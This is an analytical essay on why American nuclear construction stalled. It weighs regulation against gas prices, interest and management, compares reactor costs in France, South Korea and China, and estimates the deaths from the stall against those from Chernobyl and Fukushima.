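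Bernard Cohen, a physicist who campaigned for nuclear power, went further in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), blaming rising construction costs on regulatory "ratcheting", in which requirements were always tightened and never loosened. He wrote that large plants finished in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million, while plants of the same size finished in 1983 cost $1.7 billion. Consumer prices rose 2.2 times in that period, so the real cost rose to about four and a half times its earlier level. He pointed out that the same supposedly incompetent companies had built quickly and cheaply a decade earlier, which is a fair point against anyone who blames only the builders. But he attributed the entire increase beyond inflation to regulation, even though utilities in 1983 were also stretching out work on plants they no longer needed.

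Komanoff was more cautious than some people who cite him. In 1979 and 1980 he predicted which safety rules would follow the accident, and Koomey and Hultman say that he was largely right and that the changes were substantial. He also listed ten reasons for the industry's decline, and new regulation was only one of them.

Delay also raises interest costs, which overnight cost leaves out. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. Each dollar of overnight cost therefore meant a total of about $1.54 for the earlier plants and $2.86 for the later ones, an increase of 86%.

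The regulator caused only part of that interest. Suppose a utility spends its money evenly over the construction period, so each dollar is borrowed for half that period on average. If construction takes six years at 7% interest, each dollar has grown to $1.23 by the time the plant opens. It grows to $1.50 if construction takes twelve years, to $1.48 if the rate is 14% instead, and to $2.19 with both changes. Longer construction alone adds 27 cents and the higher rate alone adds about the same, but together they add 97 cents. About 44 cents of that comes from the combination, and there is no correct way to divide it between the regulator, which lengthened construction, and the central bank, which raised interest rates.

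Lawsuits and hearings also caused delay. Until 1992 a reactor needed one licence to build and another to operate, so opponents could raise the same objections again when the plant was finished and its owner was paying interest on the full cost. Pielke estimates that each additional year of licensing review adds about $700 million to the cost of a $10 billion plant at 7% interest. That estimate is too high for a review before construction, when the company hasn't yet borrowed the $10 billion, but about right for a finished plant waiting for permission to start. A fairly short dispute over a finished plant therefore costs much more than a slow decision before construction.

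Quality assurance rules require builders to document every weld, cable and component. Builders must record even small deviations and usually correct them before work can continue. Pielke cites a 2010 study by NRC staff that put the extra cost at 15% to 25% of construction costs, compared with rules that focus on the parts most important for safety.

ALARA can lead designers to add shielding or more space around equipment, and operators to change how they do maintenance. Critics of regulation often cite it, but neither Pielke's list of seven reasons for high costs nor the breakdown by Eash-Gates and colleagues gives a separate figure for its cost. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026), the Energy Innovation Reform Project's set of proposals for speeding up the NRC, recommends only an assessment of the standard's value. ALARA may have been expensive, but present evidence doesn't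 support attributing a large share of the stall to it.

### Where the money went

Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT tried to measure what made nuclear plants more expensive. They began with the overnight costs (construction costs excluding interest) of 107 American reactors and found a learning rate of minus 115%, meaning that the cost more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled.

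One explanation for rising costs is that every utility wanted its own design, so nobody had a chance to learn. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* rejects this and blames regulation instead. The MIT team's results lend some support to that view. As companies built more plants, costs rose for each of the four standard American reactor designs with the most capacity, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. But plants with the same reactor still differed in other ways, so the United States never really tested full standardisation.

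The team then used a government database that divides the cost of one common type of plant into 61 categories. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from *indirect costs*, which support construction and include engineers at head office, supervisors on site, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. The rest came from the reactor, the steel and the labor to install them.

In 1988 the database's compilers blamed the growing number of rules, designs that kept changing in response, rework, excessive precision in safety analyses, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the low morale that resulted. Most of these causes trace back to regulation, though the compilers also listed inadequate lead time between engineering and construction. If they were right, rules were responsible for much of the 72%, but they gave no figures.

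Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its design didn't change between 1976 and 1987, but it became more expensive, mostly because workers installed less material per hour. The rate fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. Productivity across American construction fell by only about 14% over the period they studied. In nuclear construction, the steepest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident.

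That timing points to the new rules, which required more documentation. The NRC had also begun to station inspectors at construction sites. But interviews with workers point to poor management as the main reason skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. They were waiting for materials or tools, working in overcrowded areas, or getting in the way of other crews. In a survey at six plants, missing materials and tools alone accounted for 27% of the unproductive time, or about a fifth of the working day. Rules can cause some of this, because a crew whose instructions keep changing is hard to schedule, but managers were still responsible for ordering enough tools.

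The team attributed about 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to interference from safety inspections and procedures. They attributed another 30% or so to research and development, meaning changes that needed work away from the site, such as new designs. They attributed the remaining 40% or so to what they call "worsening despite doing", a decline in on-site performance that safety rules did not directly require.

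The 30% applies only to the containment building, whose direct cost is only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant, but people often quote it as the share of nuclear cost growth that regulation caused. It also probably understates the effect of safety concerns on the building, because the team counted some of the productivity lost to quality assurance programmes as research and development. About 80% of the cost increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design that cools the reactor by natural air flow if the operators can't act. This design needed a steel shell five times as thick. The change was partly a safety improvement, but the 30% excludes it.

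It is therefore reasonable to estimate that safety requirements, broadly defined, caused at least a third of the cost growth. The indirect costs might allow a share of up to two-thirds. These limits are rough and rely on applying evidence about one building and one type of plant to the whole industry.

Newer work also finds several causes. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) links the poor productivity of the 1970s and 1980s to design changes that the NRC ordered during construction, and that of recent Western projects to starting construction before the design was complete. Both cause rework, and labour's share of the cost has grown. Heikkilä's engineering thesis, *Regulaatioerojen vaikutukset ydinvoimaloiden rakennuskustannuksiin ja -aikatauluihin* (2025), finds that differences in regulation affect both cost and construction time, and that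 building several similar units reduces both.

### Vogtle and cheap gas

If licensing had been the main obstacle, simplifying it should have helped. In 1992 Congress created a single licence to build and operate a reactor, so opponents could no longer reopen settled issues once the plant was finished. In 2002 President George W. Bush launched a programme to get new reactors running by 2010, and a 2005 law added loan guarantees and subsidies. Reactor makers promised reactors for $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt in no more than 48 months.

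Utilities proposed more than 30 reactors but dropped nearly all of them. According to Thomas (2025), in *The Next Nuclear Renaissance?*, in states where power companies compete, the plants were too risky even with subsidies. In states where a regulator sets prices, utilities feared that it wouldn't let them charge customers for cost overruns. Only two projects went ahead, both in states that had agreed to let utilities start charging customers for the plants years before they were due to open. Utilities abandoned V.C. Summer in South Carolina in 2017, after spending about $9 billion on it. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024.

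Pielke puts the cost of Vogtle at about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt including interest. That is around eight times what the makers had promised, though their figure excluded interest. He calls it the only American plant completed since 1996, but Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee went on line in 2016, 43 years after its construction began, according to *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* in *Origins*.

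Construction at Vogtle began before the design was finished, and some 30,000 workers had never built a reactor before. Suppliers had to relearn how to make nuclear-grade parts, and at times between 40% and 80% of components failed their tests. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that concrete work at Vogtle and V.C. Summer went 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's planning guidelines assumed. Regulation added to Vogtle's cost, but largely by making the builders' own mistakes more expensive, because under the quality assurance rules every failed part led to more paperwork and rework.

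The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* attributes much of the cost escalation to causes that shouldn't recur. That may be true of inexperience, if someone builds the next reactor soon. Poberejsky and Gex argue that American builders had to start from scratch because of the long break after 1979. If they are right, whatever caused the break, including caution, later added to Vogtle's cost.

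New reactors would have struggled to compete with natural gas in any case. A modern gas plant cost $722 per kilowatt in 2022 and $898 in 2023. Pielke describes this as about a twentieth of Vogtle's cost, but Vogtle's figure includes interest and the gas figure probably includes much less. The US Energy Information Administration estimates that the next large reactor would cost $7,821 per kilowatt before interest, about nine times the 2023 gas figure.

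Even that is enough to deter most investors. At 7%, the interest on $7,821 comes to about $68 per megawatt-hour. At the average gas price in 2024, fuel for a new gas plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour, and upkeep and financing would bring the total to $30 to $35. The average existing American reactor costs about $34 per megawatt-hour to fuel, operate and maintain. In a year like 2024, a new gas plant could sell power for about as much as a reactor whose construction was already paid for. No reform of construction rules could make a new reactor competitive at that price unless gas plants also had to pay for their pollution.

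Gas isn't always so cheap, and in 2022 the fuel alone cost about $44 per megawatt-hour. But it has been cheap often enough that owners have closed working reactors. Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor went back into service in 1985 and ran until 2019, when its owner closed it with 15 years left on the licence. Physics Today lists historically low gas prices and limited growth in demand among the reasons the American fleet is shrinking.

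Changes in the electricity market had already weakened the case for reactors. A 1978 law let independent companies sell power to utilities, and by 1995 their output had risen from 71 TWh a year to almost 400. Investors in these companies bore the risk of cost overruns, whereas a traditional utility could usually pass overruns on to its customers. Private investors have avoided new reactors wherever they bear this risk.

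### How much to assign to caution

No single percentage covers the whole period, because different things were preventing construction at different times.

Between 1974 and about 1985, the country had more power plants than it needed, so even cheaper reactors would have brought few new orders. Caution therefore probably explains little of the lack of orders in those years, but it explains more of the cancellations. If each of the 42 abandoned reactors had a capacity of 1 gigawatt and ran 80% of the time, they would have generated about 290 TWh a year. By replacing coal power that killed 22 people over 65 per TWh, they would have prevented roughly 130,000 deaths over twenty years. Caution can't account for all of these deaths, because the spare capacity would have led utilities to abandon some of the reactors anyway.

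From the late 1980s, when demand had caught up with capacity, high construction costs mattered more. A utility that needed a new plant could see what the last reactors had cost and choose coal or gas. If two decades of tightening rules raised costs by as much as critics believe, they did the most harm in this period. But cheap gas and competitive markets also mattered more over time, and by the 2000s they would probably have stopped most orders on their own. Other kinds of caution, such as the restrictions on new plants that sixteen states have passed since the 1970s, also kept reactors out of some places. Fossil fuel lobbying after Chernobyl came too late to have much effect on American orders.

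If safety requirements caused between a third and two-thirds of the growth in cost, and high cost was the reason for between half and two-thirds of the missing reactors, caution would account for roughly 17% to 44% of them. The range of half to two-thirds is a judgement based on the order of events, and no study has measured it. Koomey and Hultman's view that other factors mattered more than the Three Mile Island accident is consistent with the 17% to 44% estimate, but their claim concerns the accident rather than regulation in general.

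The table multiplies the estimates of deaths by three shares from about that range. The American estimate, 640,000, comes from applying a realistic coal death rate to Poberejsky and Gex's missing reactors. The worldwide estimate is several hundred thousand to 1.5 million deaths, and the table uses 500,000 as the low end. The worldwide figures also assume that the American share holds everywhere, which it may well not.

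| Share of the stall due to caution | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | About 100,000 | 75,000–225,000 |
| 30% | About 190,000 | 150,000–450,000 |
| 45% | About 290,000 | 225,000–675,000 |

The figures in the American column are probably too high, because they are based on 190 missing reactors, a number that comes from a comparison with countries that kept building. They are still large, since even 75,000 deaths would exceed most estimates of the toll from Chernobyl. But they are much smaller than the millions that people usually cite when they blame regulators for the stall.

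Some of this caution was justified. In 1975 a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant, and in 1981 engineers at Diablo Canyon in California discovered that reversed pipes had largely disabled the plant's protection against earthquakes. Stricter review may have prevented other faults. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that plants whose operating licences took 1% longer to obtain had 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents each month. The shares in the table therefore include the cost of rules that may have been worth having.

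## What comparisons between countries show

The estimate that caution caused roughly 15% to 45% of the stall is based on American evidence. France, Japan and South Korea, and later China, kept building reactors after American utilities had stopped ordering them, with different regulators and kinds of utility. If reactors also became more expensive there, American caution can't fully explain the rise in costs. If costs there held steady and the air got cleaner, the stall looks more like an avoidable mistake.

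### Whether costs had to rise

Many economists came to think that nuclear power would inevitably get more expensive as more reactors were built, but their evidence came mostly from the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. Yip, Lovering and Nordhaus point out in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power* that two of the best-known studies covered only 157 reactors, 26% of those ever completed.

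In 2016 the same three researchers published overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Lang's learning rates come from these data. The researchers summarized their findings in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank where two of them worked. They describe the American experience as an outlier. Costs rose much less in many other countries and fell continuously in South Korea. They conclude that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology".

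The journal, *Energy Policy*, printed two critiques. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argued in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that the data don't support the conclusion, because South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era. The American declines date from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the reactors involved were demonstration models of a few tens of megawatts. Others were plants of 600 to 800 megawatts that utilities bought between 1964 and 1967 under *turnkey* contracts, in which the maker delivers a finished plant at an agreed price. That price may differ from what the plant cost to build. So these early declines are poor evidence about the large reactors that followed.

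The two sides disagree about India. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus lists it among the countries with stable or falling costs, while Koomey and colleagues list it with West Germany and Canada as a country where costs rose. The two lists presumably cover different years. IFP, an American think tank that wants the United States to build more, also concludes from the 2016 data that costs rose in most countries, though the United States did especially badly.

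Both critiques also objected to leaving out interest. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues note in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that interest made up 46% of the upfront cost of an average American reactor, by Lovering's own figures. Pielke cites the same data to show that reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident took 2.2 times as long to build as earlier ones, and the delay added interest on top of the 2.8-fold rise in overnight cost.

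In Gilbert and colleagues' own data, more than 97% of 180 reactors cost more than planned. The average overrun was 117%, compared with 13% for coal, gas and similar plants, 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar.

Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that an overrun compares a final cost with an estimate, which is different from a trend in costs. They are right. If one reactor has a budget of $3 billion and costs $4 billion, and the next has a budget of $2 billion and costs $3 billion, the overrun has grown from 33% to 50% although the second reactor was cheaper. They also argued that financing conditions vary so much between countries and decades that including interest would hide whether builders were improving.

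Overnight cost is therefore the better measure of whether builders learned. But a utility that orders a reactor also pays the interest and the overruns, so the critics' measures are better for explaining why orders stopped. Lovering and colleagues showed that costs need not rise as fast as they did in the United States, but they did not show that costs commonly fell. Both sides agree that no single learning rate applies everywhere and that a country's institutions matter more.

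### France

France is the best test of whether firm state support could keep costs down. The state utility, Électricité de France, ordered reactors in large batches of the same design and managed construction itself. When an engineer had a good idea, its chief executive, Marcel Boiteux, would tell him to save it for the next series. The regulators were part of the government or answered to the state's atomic research agency, and there is no record of them defying either before 2000. French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 in a large American sample.

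In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) used little-known public records to show that French reactor costs rose substantially, even after adjusting for inflation. He estimated that the reactors installed after 1990 cost 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as those of 1974. He inferred this from the programme's yearly spending because nobody had published the cost of each reactor.

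In 2012 France's national audit court published actual construction costs for each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2013) used these in *Revisiting the Nuclear Power Construction Costs Escalation Curse* to calculate that the last reactor cost about 1.5 times as much as the first. They also report that costs grew by 4.6% a year, compared with 5.8% on Grubler's estimates. The 1.5-fold rise is hard to reconcile with 4.6% annual growth. At 5.8% a year, a 3.5-fold rise takes about 22 years, and 4.6% a year over the same period gives a factor of 2.7. The factor of 1.5 depends on only the first and last reactors, so 2.7 is probably a better description of the programme.

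Koomey and colleagues distrust the audit court's figures, which leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs and so understate the total by about 14%. But if that money was spread evenly, it would raise every reactor's cost by the same proportion and leave the trend unchanged. The omission would matter only if the later reactors accounted for most of it.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used the audited costs to look for causes of the rising costs. French wages rose faster than general inflation. Larger reactors cost more per kilowatt, since a 1% increase in size raised a reactor's total cost by 1.31%. By that ratio, the move from 900 to 1,300 megawatts added about 12% to the cost of each kilowatt. Reactors with better safety records also cost more. But costs fell as the utility built more reactors of the same type.

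Standardisation worked while it lasted, but the French kept moving to new designs. The last four reactors were a new, entirely French model, and two of them took 12 years to reach a first chain reaction. France also deliberately slowed construction in the 1980s because it had built more capacity than it needed and wanted to keep its workforce employed. Safety was probably a minor motive for the new designs. The utility wanted more output from each reactor, the manufacturers wanted more French parts, and the research agency wanted technological leadership.

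The cost of nuclear plants rose substantially in France even though regulators there almost never got in the way, which is evidence against strict regulation as the main cause of rising costs. But French costs rose much less than those in the United States, where the last plant cost about seven times as much per megawatt as the first.

### South Korea and China

South Korea imported large foreign reactors before developing its own design. A single utility designs, builds, owns and operates all of its plants. According to Lovering and colleagues, the country's costs fell by 50% from its first reactor, begun in 1971, to the most recent.

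The utility supplied the South Korean cost figures, and nobody has independently audited them. Gilbert and colleagues also found that the 2016 paper gives the number of reactors variously as 24, 25, 26 and 28, although only 24 existed in 2014. They suspect that some of the costs are estimates for unfinished reactors. Final costs usually exceed estimates, and the unfinished reactors were the newest, so including these estimates would exaggerate the decline in costs.

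South Korea's costs also started high. Its recent reactors cost around $2,000 per kilowatt, which implies about $4,000 for the first. Most reactors begun in the 1970s cost between $1,000 and $2,000 per kilowatt, so South Korea ended up near the top of what other countries had paid forty years earlier. The decline in costs is still probably real. Even Weibezahn, Steigerwald and colleagues credit the country with "rapid cost learning" in their sceptical 2026 *Energy Policy* article, *Perspectives on nuclear power*.

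Liu, He and colleagues (2025) compiled costs from public sources for a comment in *Nature*, *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, and found that the cost of building a Chinese plant has halved since 2000. Chinese builders also finish reactors in nearly half the time of recent Western projects. Liu and colleagues credit stable regulation, standardised designs, long-term government commitment and the gradual replacement of imported parts with domestic ones.

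The evidence offered for the point about domestic parts is a chart in which plants with a larger share of Chinese components cost less. But that share grew while Chinese builders were gaining experience and repeating designs, so the chart can't show how much each lowered costs. Regulation can also be both stable and strict, since a strict rule that stays the same doesn't force builders to redo finished work.

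Liu and colleagues have also corrected their chart of international costs. It had shown France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, at $4 per watt, the low end of the estimates, but French auditors have since put it above $10 per watt. The cost gap between China and the West is therefore wider than the published chart suggested. Even so, Deep Policy Lab's press release for the article, *Nature Comment* (2025), reports the researchers' warning that nuclear power in China is still not cheap.

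| Country | Change in cost per unit of capacity, before interest | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Last plant about 7 times the first | Later plants were larger and more complex |
| France | Rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5 | Estimates disagree, and the audited total is incomplete |
| South Korea | Halved from 1971 | The utility's own figures, never audited |
| China | Halved from 2000 | Compiled from scattered public sources |

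In France, South Korea and China, a few central bodies made the main decisions about nuclear power. Such countries may build plants faster because fewer local and regional authorities can hold up a project. Across the world's nuclear plants, construction tends to take longer where those authorities have more power, and observable differences in plant design don't explain this. But the pattern disappears under some statistical checks, and other differences in design could still account for it.

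Central control also made it easier to build too much capacity. France ended up exporting about a fifth of its nuclear electricity and promoting electric heating to use more of it.

### Why two studies of emissions disagree

In 2020, Benjamin Sovacool, who led the 2013 comment on Kharecha and Hansen, and several co-authors published a study in *Nature Energy* that seemed to show that reactors had done little to cut emissions. Across 123 countries over 25 years, those with more renewable electricity tended to have lower carbon dioxide emissions, but those with more nuclear power did not have significantly lower ones. Countries with a lot of one also tended to have less of the other, and Sovacool and his co-authors took this as a sign that the two crowd each other out.

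The analysis used *cross-sectional* regressions, which compare countries with one another over a given period. The estimate for renewables could use all 123 countries, but only 31 had nuclear power. Other things being equal, an estimate from 31 countries is about half as precise as one from 123. Nuclear power could therefore have cut emissions as much as renewables did without the result being statistically significant. "Not significantly lower" means only that the data can't rule out zero effect.

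When a critic objected to the unequal sample sizes, Sovacool replied that the team had tested nuclear and renewable countries separately, in two periods each. Splitting the data into four tests doesn't make the nuclear results any more precise.

In *Nuclear power and renewable energy are both associated with national decarbonization*, Fell, Gilbert and colleagues reanalysed the same data over the same periods. They revised the cross-sectional comparison and added a *panel* analysis, which follows each country through time. A panel has far more observations and can show whether a country's emissions fall as its own nuclear output rises. It can also remove the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as a cold climate or large coal reserves. The team found that nuclear and renewable power were both associated with lower emissions per person, by similar amounts and with similar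 statistical significance. Gilbert had also written the cost critique with Sovacool, so this isn't simply a dispute between supporters and opponents of nuclear power.

The reanalysis is more convincing, but both studies share weaknesses. As The Conversation's *Decarbonisation may be the wrong goal for energy* notes, the 2020 study covers 1990 to 2014 and shows correlation, not cause. France made most of its switch to nuclear power, the largest of any country, before 1990. National totals also credit the emissions savings from exported electricity to the importer rather than the producer. When Italy imports French nuclear electricity and burns less gas, Italy's emissions fall and France's don't.

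Simple arithmetic is more informative than either regression. Around 2000, French reactors generated about 400 TWh a year. At 1,045 tonnes of greenhouse gas per gigawatt-hour, coal plants would have emitted about 420 million tonnes to make the same electricity. That is 7 tonnes for each French resident, enough to roughly double the country's emissions. Gas plants would have emitted about 240 million tonnes. At the European death rates, the reactors prevented about 11,000 deaths a year if they replaced coal and about 1,100 if they replaced gas.

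Denmark's parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985, and the country turned to energy efficiency, plants that supply both heat and power and, increasingly, wind. But it still burned coal for most of its electricity well into the 1990s. Wind power eventually replaced most of that coal, but much later than reactors did in France.

### How much fossil fuel clean electricity displaced

The French calculation assumes that reactors replaced fossil fuel plants one for one. The sociologist Richard York tested that assumption in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012), using about fifty years of data from most of the world's countries. He found that each extra unit of electricity from non-fossil sources displaced less than a tenth of a unit of fossil-fuel electricity. The rest apparently added to consumption.

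If York's ratio applied to the reactors that nobody built, it would cut the estimate of several hundred thousand to 1.5 million extra deaths by at least 90%. It would also cut Kharecha and Hansen's estimate of 1.84 million deaths avoided to fewer than 184,000.

That ratio can't be right for France. Reactors made about 400 TWh of its electricity, or 80% of a total of about 500 TWh. If they had displaced only 40 TWh from fossil fuels, France would have had 140 TWh without them, about a third of what it used, not counting exports. No country as rich as France used so little. York's average probably looks so low because countries add power plants of every kind when demand is growing quickly, so clean and fossil output rise together even if each clean plant displaces a fossil one. He adjusted for income and similar factors, but those are imperfect measures of how much electricity a country was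 about to need.

The closures in the Tennessee Valley and California gave ratios much closer to one, but only over a year or two, when people's habits and appliances hardly change. The ratio over decades was probably lower. France, for example, encouraged extra consumption, and builders put electric heating in two-thirds of new homes. But much of that heating replaced oil or gas boilers, which cut pollution, a benefit that electricity statistics don't include. A long-run displacement of half to nine-tenths seems reasonable, though no study has established it.

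### The case against new reactors now

In a 2026 article, Weibezahn and colleagues examine whether reactors are worth building today. They describe their approach as "non-advocacy", but one of them is Mark Jacobson, whose earlier estimates Kharecha and Hansen disputed.

One group of researchers reran a model that another group had used to find that reactors could supply most of the electricity in a carbon-free grid. With the original assumptions, they got the same result. When they raised the cost of a reactor to $9,708 per kilowatt and cut the cost of solar panels from $1,331 to $480, the modeled grid included no new reactors. With reactors at $4,739, it included a few, only to remove the last 1% of emissions and only in Germany, France and South Africa.

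The result depends on the cost of reactors, and Weibezahn and colleagues list the same cost for every country in their model, including China. That is reasonable for the United States and Western Europe, where recent projects have cost as much or more, but less reasonable for China, where reactors cost far less to build.

The case for building wind and solar instead of new reactors is strong for most rich countries today. Estimates put power from new American reactors at $141 to $220 per megawatt-hour, against $38 to $78 for large solar farms. But these prices have little bearing on the reactors that were not built between 1980 and 2010, when solar power was still very expensive. They do limit how long the harm from the stall will keep growing, because rich countries that decline to build a reactor now will increasingly turn to wind and solar instead of coal.

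### What this does to the estimate of lost lives

France, South Korea and China kept building reactors for decades, so projections like Lang's Linear case aren't absurd. But all three relied on state-backed utilities and repeated designs. Private American companies would have needed a differently organized industry as well as lighter rules to do the same.

French nuclear costs rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. If American costs had risen by the same factor, the last American plants would have cost between a fifth and half of what they did. Safety requirements could therefore have caused a third to two-thirds of the American increase. But France also had one experienced builder and a few standard designs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of those differences.

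Caution probably explains more of the stall in some other countries than in the United States. Sweden decided to phase out its reactors after a referendum in 1980, Spain imposed a moratorium in 1983, and Italy halted its programme after a referendum in 1987. These were political decisions to stop, although high costs and surplus capacity may have made them easier. In Britain, privatisation discouraged new plants without any change in safety rules, much as competition between power companies did in the United States.

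If displacement was between half and nine-tenths, the estimate of 500,000 to 1.5 million deaths from the stall falls to 250,000 to 1.35 million. Attributing 15% to 45% of those deaths to caution, as for the United States, gives roughly 40,000 to 600,000 deaths worldwide. The lower figure is too low if many of the missing reactors would have been in countries like Sweden and Italy, and the upper figure is too high if most of the missing reactors would have replaced gas.

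## What the caution bought in safety

Caution may have caused 40,000 to 600,000 deaths worldwide, because coal and gas plants ran in place of nuclear reactors. It was excessive only if it prevented less harm than that. Nobody can count the accidents that caution prevented, so an estimate of its benefit has to start from actual accidents. Estimates of the death toll from Chernobyl, the worst of these, differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

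### The death toll at Chernobyl

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) counts only deaths that it can tie to the Chernobyl accident. It found that 134 plant workers and firefighters developed radiation sickness, and 28 of them died within months. Two others died of injuries from the explosion. Children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. By 2005, more than 6,000 people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident had developed thyroid cancer, many of them because of the accident, and 15 had died. These deaths total 45, and the number must be higher by now, though doctors can usually cure thyroid cancer.

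UNSCEAR declines to estimate deaths among the millions of people who received small doses from Chernobyl, because it considers the uncertainty too great. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, projected in 2005 that radiation would cause up to 4,000 cancer deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest doses, mainly clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated districts. If a fifth of those people, or 120,000, would have died of cancer anyway, 4,000 more deaths would be an increase of about 3%. No study could reliably detect an increase that small in countries where smoking, drinking and health care changed so much after 1991.

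Other projections cover larger populations. The World Health Organization added about 5,000 deaths among nearly 7 million people in less contaminated parts of the three countries. A team led by the International Agency for Research on Cancer projected 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. *The Other Report on Chernobyl* (TORCH), which a Green member of the European Parliament commissioned in 2006, projected 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide.

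| Source | Who it covers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | Deaths tied to the accident by 2005 | About 45 |
| Chernobyl Forum | 600,000 people with the highest doses | Up to 4,000 |
| World Health Organization | Also nearly 7 million people nearby | About 9,000 |
| International Agency for Research on Cancer | Europe, to 2065 | 16,000 (6,700–38,000) |
| TORCH | The world | 30,000–60,000 |

All but the first use the linear no-threshold model. TORCH's arithmetic shows how the model works. Scientists measure radiation dose in sieverts, and the average person receives about 2.4 thousandths of a sievert a year (2.4 millisieverts, or mSv) from natural sources. TORCH put the total dose from Chernobyl, summed over everyone in the world, at about 600,000 sieverts. Multiplying by a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert gives 30,000 deaths, and a 10% risk gives 60,000. The lower risk assumes that a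 dose does half as much harm when people receive it slowly.

Spread over the 5 billion people alive in 1986, that total is 0.12 mSv each, about what they receive from natural sources in 18 days. By the same method, natural radiation would have killed 600,000 to 1.2 million people that year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, advises against adding up tiny doses across huge populations to predict deaths. But its advice doesn't rule out the deaths, because if risk is proportional to dose, 60,000 people die even if no one can identify them.

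### Whether small doses kill

In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, describes the difficulty of detecting harm from low doses as looking for a very small increase over a very large background. At 5% per sievert, the linear model predicts that 10 mSv would raise a 20% chance of dying from cancer to 20.05%. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to follow about ten million exposed and ten million unexposed people until they died. At 100 mSv, 100,000 in each group would be enough.

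Critics of the linear model point out that few studies find harm at low doses. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) describes a report from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, that found studies have generally shown no statistically significant harm below 100 mSv when people receive the dose slowly. The Idaho researchers also argue that cells repair most of the damage. But most studies would find no significant effect at those doses even if the linear model were exactly right, so these results are weak evidence against it.

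The better evidence points to some harm well below 100 mSv. A study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, published in the *BMJ* in 2023, found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, including among workers whose total dose was under 100 mSv. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule proposed in July 2026, cites a 2020 analysis which found that the threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv, a tenth of the Idaho figure.

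None of this establishes what happens at 0.12 mSv. The linear model could overstate the harm there, or understate it, as some researchers believe. It remains the standard assumption because no alternative has enough human data to support it.

### Fukushima and the evacuation

UNSCEAR has found no harm to the health of Fukushima's residents that it can attribute to radiation. Japan's government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. The projection of 130 deaths that Neidell and colleagues used comes from a 2012 study that applied the linear model and gave a range of 15 to 1,100. Much of the fallout blew out to sea, which kept the projection low.

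The evacuation killed far more people. Neidell and colleagues used an estimate of 1,232 deaths. The official count of disaster-related deaths in Fukushima Prefecture, which excludes people killed directly by the earthquake and tsunami, has since reached about 2,300. Many of the dead were old people whom the authorities moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. The larger count also includes people who had lost their homes to the tsunami, so some of these deaths would have happened without a nuclear accident.

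Even under the linear model, the authorities seem to have moved too many people. Outside the area nearest the plant, the government evacuated places where it expected residents to receive more than 20 mSv in a year. If 150,000 evacuees each avoided 20 mSv, the evacuation would have prevented about 150 cancer deaths (150,000 × 0.02 Sv × 5% per Sv). People close to the plant would have received more, and nobody knew in the first days how large the release would be. Moving them quickly therefore made sense, but keeping the others away for years is harder to justify.

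### Soot and radiation on the same terms

The coal death rate of 28.67 per TWh is likewise based on the assumption that no dose of soot is safe, and only 0.12 of those deaths come from accidents. A fair comparison therefore has to count projected deaths for both coal and nuclear power or for neither.

The world's reactors generated 2,812 TWh in 2025. Coal plants generating the same amount would have caused about 340 deaths from accidents, or about 80,600 including deaths from pollution. The table shows how long those plants would take to match Chernobyl's death toll.

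| What the comparison counts | Chernobyl | Coal, per year | Time for coal to match Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified deaths for both | 45 | 340 | 7 weeks |
| Projected deaths for both | 60,000 | 80,600 | 9 months |
| Identified for nuclear, projected for coal | 45 | 80,600 | 5 hours |
| Projected for nuclear, identified for coal | 60,000 | 340 | 176 years |

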